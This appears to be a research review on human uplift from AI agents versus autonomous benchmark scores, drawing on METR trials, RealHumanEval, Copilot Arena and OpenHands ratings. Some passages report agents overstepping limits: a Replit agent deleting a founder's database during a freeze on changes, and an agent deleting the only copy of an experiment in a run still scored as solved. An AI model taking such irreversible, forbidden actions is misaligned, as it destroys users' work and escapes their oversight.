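Errors of direction are a leading cause of failure on long tasks, but perhaps not the main one. Rahman and colleagues report that the first mistake in failed runs was one of reasoning or planning 46% of the time. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were more common overall, but about two thirds of them followed from an earlier error. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. People located the mistakes, but language models sorted them into types, and two such models agreed only moderately on the broad categories.

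Controlled tests support the premise more directly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in fully predictable environments, so surprises could not explain their failures. Agents that picked one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while agents that considered where each choice would lead did much better. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that agents often drifted from a workable path even after finding a tool that would have moved them forward.

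A planning error can also be hard to reverse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups too early in a database repair. The agent may understand the goal and carry out each command correctly, but the order of its steps leaves it unable to restore the database.

On other tasks, people may have little direction to give. In the trial where people used an agent to reproduce published results, the agent did everything itself in most of the assisted sessions. Those tasks had a fixed target number, whereas in open-ended research someone has to decide what counts as an answer.

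### Two papers that their graders rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that data in a table have shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors.

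The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Humans stepped in only to deal with a fault in the harness, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems were poor choices of direction. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work rather than resuming the search. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

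Criticism from other AI systems didn't fix this. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But the serious objections were mixed with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A person could have helped a great deal by telling the agents which objections mattered.

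To catch the mistake, though, she would have needed to check the size of the experiments that the agents used to reject their initial hypotheses. The graders thought those hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so a researcher who read only the plan would probably have approved it.

The agents completed neither task when scored as pass or fail, so the naive prediction is no speed-up. That is almost certainly too low for a researcher who could reuse the literature review and experiment code, although Kirgis and colleagues describe the code as a sprawling set of folders. Nobody tested the same agents with a researcher directing them, so the study can't show how much better they would have done.

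Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on shifted data with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Some of the core team had previously argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation.

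### What people miss

People can find an agent's mistakes when finding them is their job. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two annotators independently searched each run for the first mistake and agreed fairly well on which step it was. Someone using an agent for her own work is unlikely to read every step so carefully. If she looks only at the end, she may see nothing wrong, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

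Slow drift is especially hard to notice. Suppose the agent reproducing SharpZO's result first switches to a smaller test set to save time, then shortens the training, and later reports the best of five runs. If the researcher compares each segment only with the previous one, she might approve every change, even though together they make the final accuracy useless for comparison with the published 79.42%. Checking each segment against her original request would make the drift easier to see.

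A plausible error can also get past someone who has stopped expecting errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research on automation, which found that people assigned to check a system's recommendations gradually stop scrutinizing them. The better the system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. An explanation that persuades without exposing errors would make this worse.

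People also lose track of work they didn't do themselves. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A person supervising that much work can't follow all of it, even if she does nothing else. If an agent asks her at the right moment, she doesn't have to spot the problem herself, but she still has to understand it.

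People sometimes notice an AI's mistake too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a business founder's database during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The case is one of 695 incidents they draw on to argue that what a person can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, as well as on the model. Their records contain only failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often people step in successfully.

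An agent can do this kind of harm in a run that counts as a success. In one run examined by Rahman and colleagues, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Checking after every five steps can't undo a deletion, so the person has to approve such an action before the agent takes it.

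### How often people step in, and what it takes

OpenAI reports that over the six months before its September 2026 post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. This is the most direct evidence that direction from people matters in machine learning research, since the tasks came from OpenAI's own research organization.

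The figure doesn't show whether every intervention was necessary. If all of those tasks would have failed without help, the agents alone would have succeeded less than half as often as they did with people, but if none would have failed, the help made no difference to the success rate. OpenAI thinks agents do need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. However, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the published figures don't include the time people spent intervening.

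People sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to direction. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people intervened to correct mistakes and break loops, but also to express preferences they had not stated and to get past awkward menus. A few took over early because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. People's behaviour fell into four patterns, from leaving the agent alone to taking the task over, so the same agent could give two users very different amounts of uplift.

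Stepping in too often also wastes time. In the checkpoint example, suppose the person catches every error but also sends back one good segment in five. The agent then does 6.5 segments of work, and she spends 97 minutes on checks instead of 78. These needless rejections would do much more harm if each check took an hour, lowering the uplift from 1.55 to 1.24, below the naive prediction.

### When a pair beats its better member

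The broadest evidence on complementarity comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

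People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average, they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
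| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but it differs significantly from the loss for making decisions. The difference between the last two rows is much larger. Two tasks from the same research team are a good example of this difference, because the AI was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
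|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

An autonomous evaluation would give the AI the same score on both tasks, but the pair does worse than that score on hotel reviews and better on birds. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, a pair that always picked the right answer when either member had it would reach 88% on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. Pairs came much closer to this limit on birds, the task people were good at. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

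This is consistent with a proof, cited in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), that a pair generally can't beat its better member if it combines their answers using only their overall accuracy.

These experiments provide little evidence about hours of joint work on a project. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could attempt alone, where working together might help most. Most of the results measure quality rather than speed, so a pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI could still be much faster than the person alone.

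The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pairs' gain over people working alone was 0.53, and the gap between the pair and its better member was −0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, and its confidence interval overlaps the one from the earlier analysis, so we can't conclude that pairs have become worse. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures, which is encouraging for agents, though other features of those experiments might explain the difference. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

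People may also need practice with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the earlier data and found tentative evidence of better results where people learned whether their decisions had been right. A programmer often learns this within minutes. A researcher who rejects an agent's idea may never find out whether it would have worked, so she may be slow to learn when to overrule the agent.

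### Tasks designed to need both

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI complement each other on programming tasks designed to combine vague requirements, diagrams or undocumented code with a lot of tedious implementation. Each of 45 students and recent graduates attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 450 versions of the tasks by itself.

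| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 18.89% | 0.67% | 31.11% |
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

A pass rate of 0.67% naively predicts an uplift of 1.007. Measured times fell from 53 minutes to 47, an uplift of 1.15, with every failure counted as the full hour. People also solved more tasks with the AI, so the autonomous score clearly understated its value here.

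However, Luo and colleagues chose tasks that AI alone almost always failed. They accepted a task design only if a baseline model passed at most 5% of its versions and each of several leading models passed at most 10%. The benchmark is therefore good for showing that complementarity can happen but unsuitable for estimating how common it is. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect stronger ones to solve some of the tasks alone.

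About half the participants also said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another algorithm. If these reports are accurate, the AI sometimes corrected the person's direction as well as supplying labour. A test that counts only human corrections would miss this contribution.

### Collaboration as a separate skill

The results so far don't account for differences in how well people work with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) examines these differences using data from 667 participants who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Access to GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. The paper calls these gains synergy, but they are measured against people working alone, so they don't show that people with AI did better than the AI alone.

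Their statistical method estimates the difficulty of each problem and two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They found that the two abilities were distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that this method predicted the data better than a version with one ability per person, by about five standard errors. It also notes that people with AI improved on problems that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.

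People with stronger theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows and believes, did better with AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people are better at working out what information the AI lacks and adapting what they tell it. They also found that ordinary moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking affected the quality of the AI's replies.

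An excellent researcher could therefore be a mediocre supervisor of agents. Her subject knowledge would help her recognize a bad experiment, but she might not see which assumption the agent is missing. But the problems in the study were much shorter than a research project, where planning and attention over several hours may matter as much as theory of mind.

### What changes as agents improve

In the checkpoint example, better agents leave people less to correct. Suppose the agent's chance of getting a step right rises from 95% to 99%, while the person still takes 15 minutes per check, misses 30% of bad segments, and redoes failed tasks by hand.

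| Agent's reliability per step | Success without checks | Success with checks | Her time without checks | Her time with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 71% | 308 min | 208 min |
| 99% | 82% | 94% | 87 min | 91 min |

At 99% reliability, her checks take slightly more time than they save, so she should let the agent finish. This is true only if she would notice a failure anyway and could fix it by redoing the task. If a failure could delete her data or put a false result in a paper, the checks might still be worth the extra four minutes.

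But people are likely to give a better agent longer tasks. With 100 steps at 99% reliability, the agent working alone succeeds 37% of the time, almost the same as before. If she checks every 25 steps, success rises to 72%, but each check covers five times as much work. If each check also takes five times as long, her uplift is 2.3, as in the original example. If she can still check in 15 minutes, her uplift is 3.2. So her advantage on longer tasks depends on whether checking time grows more slowly than the work and whether she misses more errors than before.

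Other AI systems may also do some of the correcting. *Cadence* (2026) has a second AI watch a coding agent and advise it during the run. In the successful runs analysed, the advice corrected an error in 112 cases, mostly reasoning errors, and reinforced correct work in another 134. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to spot mistakes and used it to choose among several attempts at a task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 81.8% to 90.2%. Leading general-purpose models were much worse at finding mistakes, and even the best located the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs.

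Once such a monitor is part of the harness, its corrections raise the agent's score in an autonomous evaluation. A person who would have caught the same errors gains less than the increase in score suggests. Her direction adds most when she has information that neither the agent nor the monitor has, such as which result would change her plans.

The argument for complementarity is weakest when the AI is better than the person at the judgments she is supposed to correct. She may then overrule good decisions, as people seem to have done with the hotel reviews. A researcher who has delegated most of her experiments for a year may also be out of practice at recognizing a bad one.

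## Whether the strongest autonomous models are the strongest assistants

Someone choosing between two models often has only their autonomous scores to go by. If one passes more tasks, she will probably pick it, expecting it to help her more. The scores mislead her only if they have a ranking bias, meaning that the other model would have helped her more.

In the deferral example, the less accurate AI was the better partner because it left its weakest cases to the person. It is much harder to find out how often this happens with real models and users than to show that it can happen.

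### How little a handful of models can show

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists put the same items in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D, and the order in which they help people is A, C, B, D. Two models are one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

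Agreement this close is weak evidence when there are only four models. They can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders agree with the benchmark at least this well, so a random ordering would do so one time in six. Ten models are better but still too few. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.1 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

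### Benchmark scores and programmers' time

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly people worked with models of different strength. The 243 programmers, most of them students, spent 35 minutes on short coding problems in a web editor. Some had no AI, and the rest had autocomplete or a chat window running one of seven models. The AI had no access to the problem unless the programmers typed it in, so they had to specify what they wanted, as they would at work.

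People without AI averaged 400 seconds per problem. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest on benchmarks and combines the autocomplete and chat versions.

| Model | Change in time per problem | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 0.98 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 1.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 s | 1.18 |

The benchmark order holds for the first three models but not for the last. The evidence on GPT-4o is the weakest, because the researchers added it after its release and didn't assign people to it at random. Only GPT-3.5 saved people a statistically significant amount of time, and no model significantly raised the number of problems people solved.

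Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much faster people worked with a better model. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and people finished 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. This fits the warning from Wang and colleagues that pursuing harder benchmarks may bring diminishing practical returns. However, the confidence interval for the 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so moving from CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 might have helped as much as moving from CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b.

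People's preferences were a worse guide to usefulness than the benchmark. People accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, and they rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10, against 4.2), even though only the larger one saved them time. CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the others, and many people complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. A better sign of usefulness was whether accepted code was still there a minute later. By that measure, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 both beat CodeLlama-7b.

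AI's effect also depended on the kind of problem. It cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% but increased the time for algorithmic problems by 11.4%. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so the benchmark tested models on the kind of work where they seemed to help people least.

### Votes in a code editor

All of these models are now very old, and the problems were exercises. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from programmers doing their own work. Its free editor extension showed two completions from different models, one above the other, and the programmer accepted one or ignored both. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers ranked the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength so that one with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a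 + b).

The ranking barely correlated with three static coding benchmarks, with coefficients between −0.15 and 0.10. It correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat answers, at 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions. Chi and colleagues think human feedback probably reflects something that static benchmarks don't measure.

That may be true, but ten models are too few to establish it. The interval around 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9 and overlaps heavily with the one around 0.10. Five of the ten models also had similar strengths, so their order may be largely chance, and a partly random ranking will correlate poorly with any benchmark.

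The votes provide better evidence about why rankings differ. Chi and colleagues split the data in several ways and counted how often one model's win rate against another changed substantially. Switching from algorithm design to front-end and back-end work substantially changed 28 of 90 win rates, while switching from Python to other languages changed only 6. Algorithm design made up 18% of users' work. A benchmark full of contest problems could therefore misrank models for most of the extension's users, even if it ranked them correctly for contests.

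A vote is also a limited measure of help. The median vote took seven seconds, which is long enough to judge how a snippet looks but not to run it. The extension waited for both completions before showing either, so that speed wouldn't influence the choice. In ordinary use, the slower model would have lost some of those votes.

### Star ratings for a coding agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied whole sessions with an agent. More than 15,000 people used a web version of OpenHands for their own projects, in over 36,000 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. Whenever the agent stopped work, the interface asked the user to rate it from one to five stars.

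Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. To make use of the others, the researchers trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, including the tone of the user's messages, how many she sent, and whether the agent pushed code to the repository. They then estimated the average rating for each version as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

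Suppose rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for them and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.1 + (3.8 − 4.0) = 3.9. λ should be closer to zero when the predictions are less accurate. The predictions here correlated only weakly with real ratings (0.29), but the method still narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. It assumes that unrated sessions resemble rated ones, which was mostly true, although people who gave ratings had sent more messages.

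| Change to the agent | Effect on rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.0% | 2.0% to 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −6.9% | −11.6% to −2.1% |
| Showing the user a task list | +3.1% | 1.4% to 4.9% |

A fourth comparison changed how soon the agent summarized older parts of the conversation, which saves money, and found no significant effect on ratings.

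GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, but people rated GPT-5 lower overall and on four of the seven matching kinds of task. They rated it 17.9% lower for writing code from scratch, although it was 19% ahead on the corresponding benchmark.

Chen and colleagues go further and describe the ratings and benchmarks as anti-correlated for these two models, but their evidence is poor. They report the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, while the seven pairs of differences they publish give a correlation of about +0.30. Leaving out one type of task, repairing failed automated builds, changes it to −0.35.

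The differences for individual tasks are also noisy. Ratings seem to have a standard deviation of around 1.2 stars. With 35 ratings for each model, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 0.29 stars, or 7% of the overall average. Only two of the seven differences are more than twice that. One is for writing code from scratch, where people disagreed with the benchmark, and the other is for repairing builds, where they agreed with it.

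The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is better supported, but the reason isn't clear. People sent GPT-5 fewer messages than they sent Claude Sonnet 4 (13.5 per session, compared with 19.2), and fewer of its sessions included a code push (45%, compared with 61%). Chen and colleagues suggest that people were giving up. Yet a language model that checked users' messages for problems found fewer misunderstandings in GPT-5's sessions (18%, compared with 28%) and less unfinished work, though it may have found less because it had fewer messages to check. GPT-5 also ran at its high reasoning setting, so slow replies could have annoyed people.

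### What could explain the disagreement

In SWE-Together, by contrast, models with higher pass rates clearly tended to need fewer corrections. One difference is that its users were simulated. Simulated users never get bored or abandon a session because they dislike the agent's manner, so some things that lower a star rating can't affect the result.

But simulated users don't guarantee agreement. UserSWE also uses them, and its ranking of eleven agents after one turn has a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with its ranking after eight. The margin of error is wide with so few agents, and the first turn isn't quite an autonomous test because the opening message is often vague. Vague openings affect some agents far more than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.268 higher on tasks that opened with a precise description than on the rest, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored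 0.088 lower. Wu and colleagues at Tencent conclude that testing with an idealized user overstates some agents' abilities more than others'. SWE-Together's two measures probably agree more because they come from the same sessions than because its users are simulated.

The studies also measure different things. Copilot Arena and the OpenHands deployment record what people like, and RealHumanEval showed that people can dislike the model that saves them more time. If the same was true of GPT-5, its benchmark lead might have correctly predicted time saved. We can't tell, because neither deployment measured how long the work would have taken with the other model.

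The size of the gap between models is another possible explanation. Suppose a model's value to a person is its pass rate plus an adjustment for everything else, such as speed and the quality of its questions. Suppose also that this adjustment has a standard deviation of 5 points across models.

| Gap in pass rate | Chance that the lower scorer helps more |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 39% |
| 10 points | 8% |
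| 20 points | 0.2% |

The 5 points are invented, but any such adjustment makes reversals common only between models with similar scores. This fits RealHumanEval, where the weakest model on benchmarks was also the least useful. It explains the OpenHands result less well, because GPT-5 led by more than 14% on five of the seven benchmarks. Either the adjustment can be much larger than 5 points, or those benchmarks contain the wrong tasks, or stars are a poor measure of help.

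### Testing the person and the AI together

Some researchers would avoid the problem by scoring the person and the AI together. In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", which *UpBench* (2025) describes as having people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which makes a similar argument, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting crowdworkers, keeping permanent leaderboards, and running randomized trials to measure how changing the AI affects what it and the person produce together.

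Both proposals are partly about incentives. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so a field that tests AI only when it works alone will tend to build replacements for people and neglect skills such as asking good questions. This argument would hold even if autonomous scores ranked today's assistants perfectly.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* also outlines a first version of such a test. Participants would work on real issues from open-source projects. The experiment would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with the AI in real time, and a person who hands work to the AI and returns to it later. The organizers would record how long each issue took to resolve, whether reviewers accepted the code, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether they learned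 anything.

A design like this would let experimenters measure uplift and ranking bias directly, because each model would have both an autonomous score and an assisted time on the same issues. The main difficulty is choosing the participants. Skill at working with AI varies and seems partly separate from skill at the task, so one model might rank first with experts and third with beginners. The proposal treats measuring skill at working with AI as a good place to start.

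### What each method can show

| Method | Example of the effort involved | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous test | One attempt per task, with no people | What a model does alone on fixed tasks | Everyone's time |
| Simulated user | UserSWE: a full session on each of 72 tasks, with tests after every turn | How results change with feedback | Whether real people would behave that way |
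| Live comparison | OpenHands: two to three weeks and at least 150 ratings per version | Which version people prefer for their own work | Whether the preferred version saves time |
| Controlled trial | RealHumanEval: 243 people for 35 minutes each | How much time a model saves | Small differences between models |

Of these methods, only controlled trials measure uplift itself, but they are badly suited to ranking models with similar uplift. The time people took per problem in RealHumanEval had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If people's average times vary by the same amount, a trial would need about 920 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-second difference between two models. RealHumanEval had roughly 25 to 35 people in each group. Having each person use both models would reduce the number needed, but people would have to get used to two assistants.

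Live comparisons can include thousands of people at low cost because the users are doing their own work anyway. But a developer needs a popular product to run one, and outsiders usually can't check the result because the code is private. Simulated users are much quicker to set up and can give every model the same request, but Wu and colleagues say the expense of simulating them limited UserSWE to 72 tasks.

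### The case for keeping autonomous tests

Autonomous tests have practical advantages over the other methods. A laboratory can run one on a new model the day it finishes training, then again after every change. Studies with people are harder to keep current. GPT-4o came out too late for random assignment in RealHumanEval, and GPT-5 came out after the first OpenHands comparison had ended, so the researchers had to run a separate one.

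An autonomous score also doesn't depend on which people took part. If people working with a model get better results over a year, the model may have improved, or they may have learned to use it better. Repeating the test without people helps separate these explanations. Some agents do work unattended, and for them the autonomous score is much closer to what the user needs to know.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes keeping autonomous tests for basic screening, using simulated users to try out designs, and using real participants to test systems close to release. Someone choosing an assistant could do much the same on a smaller scale. She could use autonomous scores to rule out models that are far behind, but the scores are least reliable among close rivals, so she could try the remaining few on her own work. She could also time herself, since her impression of which one helped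 more may be wrong.

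## Whether higher autonomous scores have meant faster work

People's impressions of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who worked regularly on large open-source projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it. The developers listed 246 real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. The issues took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none.

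With AI, the developers' time rose by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts, who stood to earn money for accurate forecasts, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers predicted reasonably well which issues would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

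Developers reported their own times, although most also recorded their screens. A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the issues in the AI group being, by chance, slightly harder.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

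| Likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers expected too much from AI | They believed it saved time both before and after the trial |
| They knew the code very well | AI slowed them down more on issues they were more familiar with |
| The projects were large and complex | The average project was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code |
| The AI was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code |
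| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers reported this themselves |

The first explanation matters because nobody had to use AI. If the developers had used it only when it saved time, being allowed to use it would be unlikely to have slowed them down. In the recordings that METR labelled, they used it on about 84% of the issues where it was allowed. Autonomous evaluations leave out this choice because the agent gets every task.

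It is unclear whether developers were slower with AI because they produced more code. They wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, and may have written wordier code or taken on more than the issue required. Some may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with the Cursor editor. They also think outdated models are an unlikely explanation, because most developers used leading models of the time.

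The screen recordings suggest that developers would have been no faster with AI even without the time they spent waiting for it and reviewing its output. Those two activities took about 13% of their time. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they account for about 15 minutes. The remaining work, which includes writing prompts, still takes 104 minutes, so the AI had not shortened it. This calculation is rough because the labelled recordings cover only 74 of the 246 issues.

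Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. They think AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Autonomous scores on issues from the trial

METR's *Research Update* (2025), the manual review of 18 issues from the trial, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the tests on 38% of them. The naive prediction from that score is an uplift of 1.61, but the measured uplift was 0.84. Sampling error does not easily explain the gap, because the bottom of the confidence interval for the pass rate, 19%, still predicts an uplift of 1.23, while the top of the interval for measured uplift is 0.98.

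Stricter grading would have reduced this level bias without removing it. METR judged none of the 15 attempts it reviewed ready to merge, but even a pass rate of zero gives a naive prediction of exactly 1, meaning no change in speed. The formula can never predict a slowdown because it counts no user time spent on a useless AI.

The model did about as well on these issues as its one-hour time horizon suggests. They took maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the horizon equation gives a pass rate of about 44% for tasks of that length, if success falls with task length at the typical rate. METR bases time horizons on newcomers' working times, so issues that experts finish in two hours might have been far beyond the model. METR concluded that the core of the issues was no harder for the model than its benchmark tasks of about an hour. The issues also required documentation, formatting and tests,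 which the benchmark scores didn't cover.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 18 issues are a small part of the trial, METR chose ones with good tests, and the developers used an editor with AI features rather than handing issues to an autonomous agent.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

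| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both groups in the second trial were faster with AI, though both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR calls the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, rather than work without AI. Developers running several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

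METR believes its estimates are too low because developers didn't submit some tasks. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose issues like these make up a fifth of a developer's work, measured in unaided hours, and the rest takes 4% less time with AI. Then 100 hours of work would take 80 × 0.96 + 20 × 0.1, or about 79 hours. The uplift would be 1.27, compared with 1.04 if those issues were left out. Nobody knows the real share, so we can't use this calculation to correct the estimate.

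Some of those hours may not be savings, because a developer without AI might have decided that a 20-hour issue wasn't worth doing. In that case, AI gave the project an extra feature but did not save the developer 18 hours.

### What technical workers report

A METR survey published in May 2026 asked about speed and value separately. The speed question asked how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. One version of the value question asked how many months a person would need without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's.

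Suppose a researcher works for 40 hours and completes tasks that would have taken 120 hours by hand, so her speed has tripled. Only 40 of those 120 hours were for experiments she would have run anyway. The other 80 were for extras, such as an interactive display of her data, that are worth a quarter as much per hour. If an hour's worth of experiments counts as one unit, the value of her work has risen from 40 units to 60, a factor of 1.5.

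The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders. Their median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question. When asked the same value question about different dates, respondents gave a median answer of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and their median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5.

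Self-reports like these are probably too high. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, although they may do different work or be overcorrecting. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

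The sample could add to the error. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to answer.

### Whether uplift is growing as fast as time horizons

A self-report can be wrong about the level of uplift and still be right about the trend, as long as people exaggerate by the same factor each year. The same is true of an autonomous score. To compare trends, we can first convert a time horizon into a naive prediction. For tasks of length t and a model with horizon h, METR's equation gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so

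1/(1 − p) = 1 + (h/t)^β

β is about 0.86 if a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. For the two-hour issues in METR's first trial, a one-hour horizon gives a naive prediction of 1.55.

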